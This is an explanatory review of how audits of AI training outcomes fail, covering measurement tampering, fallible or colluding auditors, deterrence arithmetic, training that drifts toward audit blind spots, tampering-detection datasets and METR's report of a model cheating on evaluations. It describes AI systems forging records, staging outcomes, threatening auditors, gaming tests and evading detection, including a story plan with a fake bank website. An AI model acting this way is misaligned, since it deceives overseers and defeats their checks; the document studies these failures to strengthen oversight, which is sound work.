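# Fooled and fallible auditors in the verification of AI outcomes

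## Why outcomes are checked twice, and how the second check can fail

Auditing, in the training of AI systems, means checking, slowly and with some effort, whether an apparent success was real. It is needed because developers train many systems by reinforcement learning on outcomes. The system attempts a task, a measurement shows whether it succeeded, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. The score that guides this process is called the reward. In a board game, the measurement and the outcome are the same, since the rules settle who won. In most practical work, the measurement is only a proxy for the outcome. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) mentions test cases as a proxy for a program's intended behaviour, and the time people spend on a website as a proxy for their satisfaction with it.

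Another of their examples is an AI system that operates a power plant. The owner wants electricity but cannot be in the turbine hall every day, so the owner gives the system one point of reward for each day on which two meters show full output. Both meters are on the line that carries power to the grid. Reading them costs almost nothing, so the owner can do it every day. An inexpensive signal like this, applied to every outcome, is a cheap measurement.

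The system can earn its point without generating any electricity, either by buying power and reselling it through the meters or by breaking into the meters and changing what they show. Both are measurement tampering, because they make the measurements look good without achieving the outcome the measurements are meant to track. Roger and colleagues use the term only when the measurements are too robust to all fail at once by chance. If one meter shows full output while the plant is idle, it may be broken, but if two do, somebody or something has probably arranged it. Whether the system has exploited a badly written reward or corrupted a well written one depends on whether the owner's written rule awards the point when the meters show output or when the plant generates electricity.

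When both meters show full output, the day is a real positive if the plant produced that output and a fake positive if it produced nothing. Roger and colleagues avoid the more familiar term "false positive" because it refers to a mistaken prediction, while these terms describe what happened that day. Training on meter readings alone rewards real and fake positives equally, so the system will tend to learn to fake the readings if that is easier than producing the output.

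### The case for random audits

Suppose the owner now audits the system by sending inspectors on randomly chosen days to look into the furnace, check the fuel deliveries and take their own readings. Daily audits would cost too much, but random timing partly makes up for their infrequency, because the system cannot tell which days are safe for tampering and the owner can set the penalty for a discovered fake higher than the reward it would have earned. The audits also produce correct labels. For each inspected day, the owner learns whether the meter readings meant what they seemed to mean, and can train the system on the inspectors' findings instead of the meter readings.

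The idea is much older than its use on AI. Economists study inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. They also study models of costly state verification, in which one party reports a result and the other must pay to confirm it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) draws on this literature, part of which works out when it is best to audit at random and to let the chance of an audit depend on what the other party reported. At the plant, for example, nobody needs to send an inspector on a day when the meters show nothing, because that day has earned no reward that an inspection could take away. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) presents a formal model in which an agent may misreport a private fact about itself. The principal sets a probability of audit for each possible report, bears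 a cost for every audit and collects a penalty from every misreporter it audits.

In machine learning, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed a small trial of the labelling half of the idea. A simulated agent would learn to balance a pole on a cart while receiving its reward on only a random 10% of episodes, to test whether it could learn nearly as quickly as with a reward every time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also include the penalty in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They run a weak verifier on every answer a language model gives and a strong verifier on a limited share of the answers the weak one accepts. An accepted answer earns a reward *a*, and a rejected one earns a smaller reward *b*. When the strong verifier catches a fake, the reward falls either to *b*, the same as for a rejected answer, or to 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below *b* as *a* is above it. If a good day at the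 plant earns one point and a bad day earns none, a caught fake would score 0 under the milder rule and −1 under the harsher one.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, base their version on models of income tax evasion. An answer that is not audited keeps the reward from the first measurement, while an audited answer receives its true reward minus a fine on any overstatement beyond a set tolerance. Under this rule, the plant's owner would pay for the electricity that the inspectors could confirm and fine the system for any excess on the meters beyond the tolerance.

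Li and colleagues also test a correction from survey statistics that makes checking a small sample equivalent, on average, to checking everything. Suppose the inspectors come one day in twenty, and the owner deducts twenty points for a caught fake instead of one, so that the system's score for that day is 1 − 20 = −19. A system that fakes every day then scores 1 on each of nineteen days and −19 on the twentieth, for a total of 0, the same as if the inspectors had come every day.

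Sampling has limits that even a good inspector cannot remove. Roger and colleagues point out that a check that takes too many resources to apply to every action may miss the rare one that does irreparable damage. Random visits suit an ongoing fraud, since inspectors who miss it one day may find it the next, but they offer very little protection against a single action that destroys the boiler. The verdict must also arrive in time for the training process to use it, which Roger and colleagues guess means within about a week for most purposes.

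Even if the stakes on any one day are low and the verdicts come promptly, everything above depends on the inspectors finding out what happened. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that the strong verifier is reliable and that its errors are independent of the system in training. This is a reasonable assumption for their tasks. In one cheat they study, the system overwrites the target number of an arithmetic puzzle so that a wrong sum passes the test, and the strong verifier simply compares the answer with the original puzzle. But they note that they have not tried a strong verifier that is expensive or imperfect, and a power plant inspection is both.

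Research on measurement tampering starts from nearly the opposite assumption. For Roger and colleagues the core difficulty is that overseers cannot obtain the truth even about a subset of the suspect cases, because these are the cases that people do not understand. Labels would have to come from some further measurement, such as a person's judgement, and they want methods that still work when the AI can fool that person too. (For this reason, among others, the trusted portion of their test datasets contains no labelled examples of tampering.)

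Both starting points can be right, but for different jobs. Electricity is a concrete, immediate product, and Roger and colleagues count the plant among the tasks where good measurements, free of tampering, would prevent most failures. They contrast it with research whose value people can recognise only once someone has solved the whole problem. A reader commenting on a follow-up post by the same group, *Measurement Tampering Detection as a Special Case of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), similarly argues that tampering brings little advantage where there is plenty of expensive human oversight, but that people will sometimes want AI to do things humans cannot oversee effectively. The plant is therefore a rather favourable case for audits, though they can still fail there.

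### Four ways an audit fails

The evidence may be forged. Inspectors read delivery notes and control-room screens, so the system might write notes for fuel that never came and feed the screens last month's figures. It might also run the turbine for the two hours of the visit and shut it down when the inspectors leave. The follow-up post on weak-to-strong generalization gives the example of replacing a camera feed with made-up footage. That forges a cheap measurement, but expensive measurements could be forged too. A commenter on the post imagines human raters who judge the system's work from a long report on its actions and their consequences. The commenter sees the main threat as tampering with the report, with how information gets into it, or with how the rater feels about it.

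An inspector may also err when no one has deceived her. She might see a spinning turbine and conclude that the plant is producing, though the generator has been idle since morning. Or she might find a furnace cold during an hour's maintenance and reject a day of good output. An AI model acting as inspector can make the same sort of mistakes. Roger and colleagues have a category for bad behaviour that human overseers see but do not recognise as bad, and they observe that training does not remove such behaviour even when the overseers keep supervising throughout.

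An audit can also miss what the meters miss, even when its instruments work and the inspectors read them correctly. Suppose the inspectors stay out of the boiler house and clip a better meter of their own to the outgoing line. Their meter will expose a meter that the system has altered, but not resale, because bought electricity flows through it exactly as it flowed through the old ones. AI auditors may share blind spots for a less visible reason. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models, the AI models that score answers during training, make correlated errors when they have the same pretraining, the first long phase of learning from text.

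Finally, the auditor may collude with the system it checks by suppressing or distorting a finding to the system's benefit. The inspector finds the furnace cold but reports that the plant is in good order, perhaps because the system has offered him something or because he wants to keep the contract. Economists call this the problem of a privately informed monitor. One of their solutions is for the employer to arrange occasional violations to test the monitor. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* discusses this approach.

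Only the colluding inspector knows the truth. The others believe what they write, so they need a different remedy. Higher pay for honest reports does not help an inspector who has been fooled by a forged delivery note, and a better instrument will not stop a colluding inspector from leaving out its reading.

The failures differ again in who brings them about. Forgery is always somebody's work, and usually that of the audited system, though a fuel supplier who bills for coal he never delivered could deceive the inspectors just as well. A plain error needs no culprit, and a shared blind spot exists before the system has done anything; the system merely ends up in it. Collusion can go either way. If the system threatens or bribes the inspector, the system is the cause, whereas an inspector who protects his contract may act without a word from the system. (Threats against annotators appear in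 the follow-up post as a form of measurement tampering. An annotator who gives way to one knows the truth, and so belongs with the colluders and not with the deceived.)

These boundaries are less firm than they look. A system that earns reward whenever an inspector errs may learn to produce plants that inspectors misjudge, and the error is then hard to call innocent. All four failures can also leave the same record in the owner's files, a fake positive with a passed audit.

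### Audit rate, detection probability and false alarm rate

The audit rate, *q*, is the probability that the owner audits a given outcome. With one visit in twenty days, *q* = 0.05. The other two quantities describe what happens once the inspectors are there. The detection probability, *d*, is the probability that an audit of a fake positive exposes it, and the false alarm rate, *f*, is the probability that an audit condemns a real success:

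*d* = P(the audit condemns the outcome | the owner audits it, and it is a fake positive)

*f* = P(the audit condemns the outcome | the owner audits it, and it is a real positive)

The original version of the remedy assumes *d* = 1 and *f* = 0. If *d* and *f* are equal, the inspectors condemn real and fake days equally often, so their verdict doesn't help tell the two apart, however long they spend at the plant.

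A fake is exposed when the owner hears of it. An inspector who discovers nine fakes in ten but reports only half of them has *d* = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The probability that a given fake day is exposed is then *q* × *d* = 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225, or about 1 in 44. Whether such a small chance deters tampering depends on how the penalty compares with the reward at stake.

Forgery and collusion lower *d* and generally leave *f* unchanged, while honest error can lower *d* and raise *f* together. Roger and colleagues think it matters most to notice work that looks right and is wrong. In their view, a low reward for work that looks wrong and is right does less damage, since it merely encourages the system to do good work that also looks good. That seems correct, but it assumes that good work can be made to look good to this particular auditor, and a heavy penalty makes each false alarm more harmful.

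With a twenty-point charge and imperfect inspectors, a fake day no longer earns 0 on average. It earns 1 − 20*qd*, which is 1 − *d* at *q* = 0.05. By the same arithmetic, a real day earns 1 − *f*. If *d* = 0.45, faking earns an average of 0.55 points a day. Doubling the visits while halving the charge would not change that average, because the charge multiplied by the audit rate would still be 1.

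The value of *d* also depends on which methods the system uses to fake its results. Suppose the team that clips its own meter to the outgoing line exposes 80% of altered meters and none of the resale. If the system splits its faked days evenly between the two methods, *d* = 0.4. Training punishes the altered meters but not the resale, so the system moves towards resale and *d* falls towards zero, even though the inspectors are just as careful as before. Li and colleagues expect the same of their own scheme: a strong verifier with blind spots would push the system towards them in training. The audit's errors are then no longer independent of the system, and the *d* that the owner measured last year may be a poor guide to how many of this year's fakes the audit will catch.

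## What random audits achieve when they can be fooled

Whether tampering pays depends on what the system could earn by doing the work, and honest work sometimes fails. Suppose a passed outcome earns 1 point and a failed one earns nothing, and honest work succeeds with probability *s*, so that it earns *s* points on average. Tampering always produces a pass. With probability *qd*, however, an audit takes place and exposes the fake, and the system then forfeits the point and pays a penalty *L*. The average score for tampering is therefore

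(1 − *qd*) − *qdL* = 1 − *qd*(1 + *L*)

and audits deter it when this is no more than *s*:

*qd*(1 + *L*) ≥ 1 − *s*

The right-hand side is the temptation, the extra points per attempt that the system would collect if it faked everything and nobody checked. The left-hand side is what the audits take back. (An exposed fake scores −*L* here. The twenty-point charge in the earlier example left it at −19, which corresponds to *L* = 19.)

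If a power plant can honestly reach full output on six days in ten and the penalty is 20, *qd* must be at least 0.4 / 21, or about 0.019. If the inspectors expose nine fakes in ten, an audit rate of 2.1% suffices, or roughly one visit every seven weeks. If they expose one in ten, they must visit on 19% of days. If they expose one in a hundred, no audit rate suffices, because even with a visit every day, faking earns 1 − 0.01 × 21 = 0.79 points against 0.6 for honest work.

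Harder work also requires more frequent audits. At *d* = 0.9, a plant that can honestly succeed on only 10% of days needs audits on 4.8% of days, while one that succeeds on 95% of days needs them on less than 0.3%. The incentive to cheat is greatest on tasks the system can rarely do, and auditors may well find those tasks the hardest to judge.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, derive a condition of the same form for two AI agents, a trader that proposes deals and a risk manager that sometimes audits the claims attached to them. Their detection probability already combines the chance of an audit with the chance that the audit catches the fault, as *qd* does. They also include the cost of preparing each report, but this term has the wrong sign in their printed inequality. By their payoff formulas, a lie that costs more to prepare than the truth should need less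 deterrence.

### What false alarms cost honest work

Inspectors visit honest plants too. With probability *qf* they audit a real success and condemn it, which costs the system the same 1 + *L* points. Honest work then earns *s*[1 − *qf*(1 + *L*)], and the condition becomes

*q*(1 + *L*)(*d* − *sf*) ≥ 1 − *s*

A false alarm rate of 1% hardly changes the audit rates above. The requirement stays at 2.1% for *d* = 0.9 and rises from 19% to 20% for *d* = 0.1. What changes more is the reward left for honest work. At the lowest audit rate that still deters tampering, an honest system earns

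*s*[1 − *f*(1 − *s*) / (*d* − *sf*)]

This expression does not depend on *q* or *L*. Any combination of auditing and punishment just strong enough to stop tampering lowers the honest system's average by the same amount, so the owner cannot reduce that loss by auditing less and punishing more, or the reverse. Only a more accurate audit reduces it. With *f* = 1%, the honest average is about 0.60 at *d* = 0.9, 0.57 at *d* = 0.1 and 0.43 at *d* = 0.02.

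At *d* = 0.01 it is zero. A heavier penalty can satisfy the first inequality in that case, for example *L* = 39 with daily visits. But if the inspectors also condemn one real success in a hundred, any penalty heavy enough to make tampering no longer worthwhile does the same to honest work, and the system then does just as well by leaving the plant switched off.

### What the standard models take an audit to reveal

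Most formal work on audits sets *d* = 1 and *f* = 0, usually without comment. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) considers an agency that gives a scarce resource, such as housing, to *k* applicants based on partly self-reported facts. The agency can audit *B* people. A liar it catches loses the resource, worth 1, and pays a fine *c*. One condition that guarantees truthful reports is (1 + *c*)(*B*/*k*) ≥ 1, which is the deterrence inequality for a perfect audit and an applicant who would get nothing by telling the truth (*s* = 0). An audit in this model establishes whether the report is true. In the paper's example, however, a caseworker asks an applicant's associates about drinking or drug use, and associates sometimes lie to protect a friend.

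*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* uses "adversarial" in a narrow sense. Several patterns of reporting may be stable once the principal has announced its audit probabilities, and the model assumes that the agents settle on the one that is worst for the principal. The agents never lie to the auditor, only in their reports. A footnote allows for a weaker audit that detects a false report without discovering the true facts, but this audit also catches every lie it examines.

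Some of the model's results carry over to fallible audits. Agents who would receive more than a cut-off amount by telling the truth do so, and those below it misreport, much as a system with a high *s* has less reason to tamper. However, the result that a larger penalty can only help the principal and social welfare depends on perfect audits. When audits raise false alarms, any penalty beyond what deterrence requires falls on honest agents for no benefit. The model also assumes a penalty at least as large as the payment, so that nobody certain of being audited would lie. If audits caught one lie in a hundred, deterring such an agent would take a penalty a hundred times the payment.

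These models still work when the detection probability *d* is below 1, provided *d* is known and fixed. The principal can replace *q* with *qd* throughout and audit more often, as long as the required rate stays below 1. This adjustment can fail when *d* depends on what the audited party does.

### How training lowers the detection probability

Reinforcement learning samples attempts, scores them and makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common. It doesn't calculate the inequality, so its results depart from the formula even when the audit is reliable. Li and colleagues trained a language model on programming problems that it could pass by supplying its own test function for the grader to run. At the start, about a quarter of its attempts were fakes. If a pass is worth one point more than a failure, their harsher penalty is *L* = 1, so with random checks on a third of the passes, a fake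 earned an average of 1 − 0.33 × 2 = 0.34 points. By the inequality, faking should still have scored better on average than honest attempts on any problem that the model could solve honestly less than about a third of the time. Faking did persist, making up between 36% and 56% of attempts in the last ten steps, compared with 53% with no audits.

Li and colleagues checked the same fraction of passes but started with the problems on which the fewest attempts had passed, and fakes nearly vanished within about ten steps. Their training method compares attempts at the same problem, so it most strongly reinforces a lone successful fake among many failures. Wang and colleagues used a different targeting rule and found random and targeted audits about equally effective per audit, so targeting is not certain to help.

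The formula also implies that a larger fine can make up for less frequent audits, as in the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime and punishment. Wang and colleagues tested this by auditing 2%, 5% or 20% of answers and setting the fine so that the audit rate times the fine was always 1. The trained model's win rate against its starting version, as judged by AI, rose by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate. With 2% of answers audited and the heaviest fine, the win rate was 67.2%, barely different from the 66.6% without audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise, because a few heavily fined answers dominate each training update when audits are rare.

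Li and colleagues also point out that many training runs divide scores by their spread within a group of attempts. In a group of sixteen, this prevents any score from falling below −3.75, however large the penalty. When they audited a tenth of the passes with a penalty several times heavier, fakes fell to 2% of attempts, then rose to 10%, and reached 45% when they continued the run. The worked example's audit rate of 2.1% relies on a twenty-point penalty, so it is probably too low for reinforcement learning.

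Errors in the audit weaken the training signal and can reverse it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training on a grader with fixed error rates and finds that the direction of training depends on the sign of Youden's index *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. For an audit, these rates are 1 − *d* and *f*, so *J* = *d* − *f*. Training on the verdicts favours correct behaviour when *J* is positive, though less strongly as *J* shrinks, and favours the wrong behaviour when *J* is negative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on noisy graders, reports the same factor in several earlier analyses.

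But an average *J* can hide a type of cheating that inspectors never catch. If inspectors never notice resold electricity and have a false alarm rate of 1%, *J* for resale alone is −0.01, however well they detect altered meters. Training on their verdicts would then mildly favour resale over real generation.

A toy calculation quantifies the drift towards resale. Suppose that at first 90% of a system's attempts are honest, 9% alter the meters and 1% use resale. Auditors check 5% of passes, with *L* = 20 and no false alarms, and expose 90% of the altered meters and 1% of the resale they check. Altered meters then earn 0.055 points on average, honest work 0.6 and resale 0.99. Suppose also that each unit of training multiplies each method's share by *e* raised to its average score, then rescales the shares to sum to one.

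| Units of training | Fakes among passed outcomes | Detection probability *d* | Audits that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.81 | 13% |
| 5 | 12% | 0.08 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 48% | 0.01 | 0.5% |

At first the audits satisfy the deterrence inequality, because *qd*(1 + *L*) is 0.85 and the temptation is only 0.4. But 0.85 is an average across methods of cheating, and the audits do not deter one of them. Halfway through, the owner sees that audit failures have dropped by more than 90% and has good reason to be pleased. By the end, nearly half of the passes are fake, and audit failures are rarer than ever.

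How quickly this happens in practice depends on whether the system ever finds a way to fool the audit, which the toy calculation assumes it does. These experiments provide little direct evidence, since both teams used reliable audits. Wang and colleagues did look for evasion of a targeted audit, which took place whenever two reward models' scores differed by more than a set amount. They found an excess of 3.7% in answers just below that threshold, but the difference from the figure under random audits was not statistically clear.

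### An agent that tests its monitor

An agent may also change its behaviour because it learns something about the auditor. *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) models an agent who gains *B* per day from manipulation and loses *K* when detected. A good monitor detects full-time manipulation at a rate *λ* per day, and a bad one never detects it. Neither the agent nor the monitor knows which type she is, but they share an estimate *p* of the probability that she is good. Detections are public.

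Only a good monitor can catch him, so each day of undetected manipulation is evidence that she is bad. Even if she keeps up her skills, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) that she is good fall by a factor of *e*^*λ* each day.

Suppose *B* = 1, *K* = 20, *λ* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.7. An agent who thinks only about today will behave, because he would gain 1 by manipulating and expects to lose 0.1 × 0.7 × 20 = 1.4. He would manipulate only if *p* were below *B*/(*λK*) = 0.5. An agent who looks ahead also considers what he might learn about the monitor. If she is bad, he can manipulate forever, which is worth 20 points at a discount rate of 5% a day. If she is good, he loses about 6.7 points on average by manipulating until she catches him. Provided she maintains her skills, manipulating is worthwhile whenever *p* is below 0.75, so he tries it. After ten days without detection *p* is 0.46, and after thirty it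 is 0.10. His estimate of the daily risk has then fallen from 7% to 1%, so he has less reason to stop than he did at the start.

The monitor's ability may also decline. In the model, she must work to keep her skills current, and she is rewarded only for detections. While her reputation is high enough to deter all manipulation, she has nothing to detect and lets her skills lapse. Later, after a long run without a detection, she concludes that she lacks ability and stops trying. A term limit reduces manipulation because what the agent has learned about one monitor loses its value when she is replaced. For AI audits, the nearest equivalent would be to change the audit method before the system has adapted to it.

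Marinovic and Szydlowski contrast their theory with Becker's, which leaves out uncertainty about detection and what an offender learns from getting away with it. Training only partly parallels their theory. Their agent may wrongly conclude that the monitor is weak, since a good monitor can be unlucky, and then only his estimate of the risk has fallen. In reinforcement learning the true *d* falls, and the system need not hold any belief about its auditors. Their basic model also ends at the first detection, whereas training continues after a fake is exposed, with that method slightly less likely and the others still available.

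They also find that when one monitor can punish several agents separately, the agents manipulate less than a single agent would, because each would rather leave the risky testing to the others. Copies of one AI model that train on pooled results don't have this reason to hold back.

### Estimating how much tampering there is

An owner who wants to know how common tampering is will turn to the audit log. Let *r* be the share of audits that fail and *t* the share of passed outcomes that are fake. Failed audits consist of exposed fakes and false alarms, so if the owner audits passes at random,

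*r* = *td* + (1 − *t*)*f*, and therefore *t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The same number of failed audits can come from very different rates of faking. Suppose 30 of a thousand audits fail and the false alarm rate is 1%. If inspectors expose 90% of fakes (*d* = 0.9), about 22 of the thousand passes (2.2%) are fake, and the failed audits are 20 exposed fakes and 10 false alarms. If they expose only 10% (*d* = 0.1), about 222 (22%) are fake, and the failed audits are 22 exposed fakes and 8 false alarms.

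The uncertainty is wider than that, because the same log is compatible with any detection probability *d* from 3% to 100%, which implies a share of fakes anywhere from 100% down to 2%. More audits do not help much. A thousand audits are enough to estimate *r* to within about one percentage point, and ten thousand would do better, but the tenfold gap between 2.2% and 22% comes from not knowing *d* and would remain.

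Corporate fraud shows how much the correction can matter. Marinovic and Szydlowski cite research by Dyck and colleagues finding that monitors detect fraud at only 4% of companies in a given year and miss around 70% of manipulation. If *d* is about 0.3 and false alarms are negligible, the share of companies with fraud would be roughly 13%.

The same algebra can also correct rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes an experiment with a grader that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones. One of its corrections subtracts the first error rate from each reward, then divides the result by 1 minus the sum of both rates, or 0.7. Average results on six mathematics benchmarks were close to those from training with perfect rewards. But the experimenters injected the errors at random, so they knew the exact rates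 and the model could not cause errors in its favour.

Neither condition holds when the system is learning to fool the audit. In the toy calculation, an owner who correctly measured *d* = 0.81 at the start and kept using that value would estimate, after ten units of training, that 0.6% of passes were fake, when the true figure is 48%.

The owner also can't recover *d* by studying the log more closely, because it records only verdicts, and the verdict on a fake that fooled the inspectors looks the same as the verdict on a real success. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related result about the grader used in training. What a developer observes during training is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that the grader accepts, or to guarantee reducing them without losing correct answers. The paper's remedy is to add feedback from audits, which works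 if it outweighs the pressure towards errors from the grader's own rewards. This feedback has to be about correctness, so if the audits also accept wrong answers, the same problem seems bound to arise with them. The owner then needs outcomes whose correctness is known in some other way, such as planted cases.

A recent capability evaluation shows how much a result can depend on how evaluators treat suspect runs, even when they have caught them. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published its findings on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer, and in others it made intermediate submissions containing exploits that revealed information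 about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

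According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. Discarding the suspect runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR instead relied on other benchmark results, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

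All three estimates also depend on detection. A cheat that METR missed would count as a success in every row of the table, so undetected cheating would make even 11.3 hours too high. The model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks that telling whether a model behaves better or just evades detection requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release does not provide.

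## Forged records and staged outcomes

An auditor needs genuine evidence to expose a fake, but she rarely witnesses the outcome herself. At a power plant, for example, a generator either runs or stands idle. A control computer records its output, a screen displays the record, and someone, often the audited AI system itself, explains the figures. The auditor then reaches a verdict. The AI system may be able to interfere at any point in this process.

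| Point on the path | Interference by the system | Where an auditor could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| World | Runs the generator only during visits | The same generator at another time |
| Record | Logs fuel that never arrived | The supplier's own books |
| Display | Shows last month's figures on the screen | The log behind the screen |
| Explanation | Reports maintenance it never did | The machine, or a log of the work |

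An auditor who doubts the explanation can check the display, then the record, then the world. But if the system has staged the world, she has nothing further to check. Carmakers have done this with defeat devices, an example from *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022). Software in the cars made the emissions controls work better during a test than on the road. The regulator could measure the exhaust correctly during the test and still be wrong about how much the car polluted on the road.

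### Redwood Research's tampering datasets

In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four text datasets to test whether a detector could find forgeries that no measurement reveals. They wrote the tampering into the data instead of training a system to tamper.

In the generated stories dataset, OpenAI's model GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must earn a set profit by a deadline and deposit it in a company account. Each story gives the AI's plan but stops before the plan is carried out. An auditor is then supposed to look up the balance on the bank's website, telephone the bank, and go through the transactions, contacting some of the customers. GPT-4 predicts what each of these checks would show, without anyone performing them. A check counts as positive only if the auditor would find the profit and nothing suspicious. GPT-4 also provides the true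 label by answering whether the account really holds the money.

In one fake positive, an AI with two months to earn $5 billion decides to make its overseers believe it has done so. It plans a copy of the bank's website, a message telling the auditor that the bank has changed its web address, a network of invented transactions, and synthetic voices to answer if she phones the invented customers. None of this changes the bank account. The plan doesn't mention the auditor's call to the bank, yet GPT-4 predicted that this check would pass too. She might take the bank's phone number from the fake website, but the prediction still adds weight to Roger and colleagues' own concern that GPT-4's predictions may not be reasonable.

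The dataset has 3,825 training stories, of which 13% are fake positives and 16% are real positives, and 675 validation stories. Suspicious words don't reliably distinguish fake positives from real ones, because some of the AIs that really earn the money do so by hacking or identity theft.

The diamond dataset is simpler and much larger. Each case is a short computer program with a list called a vault, which starts with a diamond in it. A protector takes one to four actions and a robber takes three to five. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". The robber can stage the outcome with decoys, since some objects share the diamond's hardness, others its shine, and others its printed name. The program can also falsify the record by overwriting the functions that take the measurements.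 In one published example, the protector alters the shine and name measurements, and the robber then leaves behind a rock as hard as a diamond.

Roger and colleagues made eight versions of this dataset, each with 5,000 trusted cases and 20,000 untrusted ones. In the trusted cases, the actions are simple enough to rule out tampering, so the measurements are always right. The untrusted cases include 2,000 fake positives and 3,000 cases in which the measurements disagree.

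Their best method overall uses those contradictions. They first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text of each case, on the theory that this requires inferring what happened. They next trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted cases with contradictory measurements. They then applied the probe to cases where every measurement was positive and treated a resemblance to the contradictory cases as a sign of tampering. The method needs no true labels for the untrusted cases.

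They scored each method by how often it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For comparison, they trained another probe on the true labels. An owner could not do this in practice, but it shows how much of the truth the model's activations contain.

| Dataset | Training cases | Probe trained on contradictions | Probe trained on true labels |
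|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 0.93 | Better, by a disputed margin |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | Best method, but far from perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Text properties | 5,313 | Better than simple baselines | Clearly better |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | Worse than simple baselines | Better, but still weak |

The dispute over the diamond result is within the paper. Its results section puts every method well short of the probe with true labels, while its summary table has four methods coming close. (The text properties dataset asks whether a passage met a condition, judging by edits that other conditions could also have caused. The function correctness dataset asks whether a program that passes its tests is right.)

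To use such a probe, an owner must choose a score below which an outcome counts as fake. Roger and colleagues did this for the diamond dataset without true labels, by fitting two bell curves to the scores. They aimed to let 5% of fakes through and let through 3.8%, a detection probability of 0.96. The false alarm rate is probably much worse. If the scores of real and fake cases followed bell curves of equal width, a ranking score of 0.93 would mean that the same cut-off flagged about 38% of real successes as fake. A probe like this is better suited to choosing which outcomes to audit than to deciding which ones to penalize.

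These results are from 2023, on models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Roger and colleagues wanted later work to use systems that tamper on their own and to test whether the detectors still work after training that rewards evasion. The 2026 studies of overclaiming and of agents' records make progress on the first request by observing agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) that misreport their work without being scripted to, but neither study trains agents against a detector.

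### What a botched forgery leaves behind

The probe relies on the argument that failed tampering tends to leave contradictory records, while an honest failure tends to leave consistent evidence of the failure. Suppose two cameras watch a vault. A robber who hacks both leaves no trace, but a robber who hacks only one leaves two films that contradict each other. An honest protector who fails leaves two films of an empty vault. If the contradictory films and the successful forgeries come from the same kind of plan, a detector that learns to recognise the plan from the contradictory cases may also recognise it in the successful ones.

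Roger and colleagues call this view speculative. They acknowledge that a complete forgery leaves no contradiction, and that some kinds of tampering might leave none even when they fail. Contradictions also quickly become rarer as the forger improves. Suppose a system must forge three measurements and succeeds at each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It then completes 73% of its forgeries and leaves a contradiction in 27%, or more than one for every three that succeed. If it succeeds at each with probability 0.99, it completes 97% and leaves about one contradiction for every 33 successes. The diamond dataset had three contradictions for every two fakes because its designers chose the proportions.

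Training also makes contradictory evidence rarer, since a system that loses reward for it learns to produce less. Roger and colleagues suggest getting more examples of partial tampering either by having people write them or by training a copy of the system with a weaker penalty for contradictions, in a setting where tampering can do less harm. Training a copy would help only if its clumsy forgeries resembled the original system's skilled ones.

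Another risk is that the detector learns to recognise only tampering that an auditor would discover. When Roger and colleagues used a version of the stories that stated outright whether the auditor would find signs of tampering, the probe stopped working. They suggest that it may have learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence, which does not help detect a successful forgery. Training the whole model instead of a probe worked much better, with some variants scoring between 0.9 and 0.95, but an AI that reasons carefully about what its auditor will notice could cause the same failure in practice.

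The other gap is that outsiders may tamper too. In some of the stories, hackers try to convince the auditor that the AI has missed its target when it may have met it. Evidence of interference was always likely if the AI earns the money and defends the bank records against the hackers, just as it was if the AI forges the records, so the argument can't be used to distinguish the two cases. At the power plant, a rival who attacks the meters could make an honest system look guilty, and an owner who trained the system on the detector's verdicts would be penalizing it for the rival's attack.

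Contradictions can also arise without tampering, since a program with an ordinary bug will often pass some tests and fail others. Roger and colleagues note that, for this reason, their function correctness dataset lacks strong evidence of tampering, which may be why the probe did so poorly on it. The argument's failure here matters because software is the work for which developers most often use tests as the measurement.

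### False accounts without forged evidence

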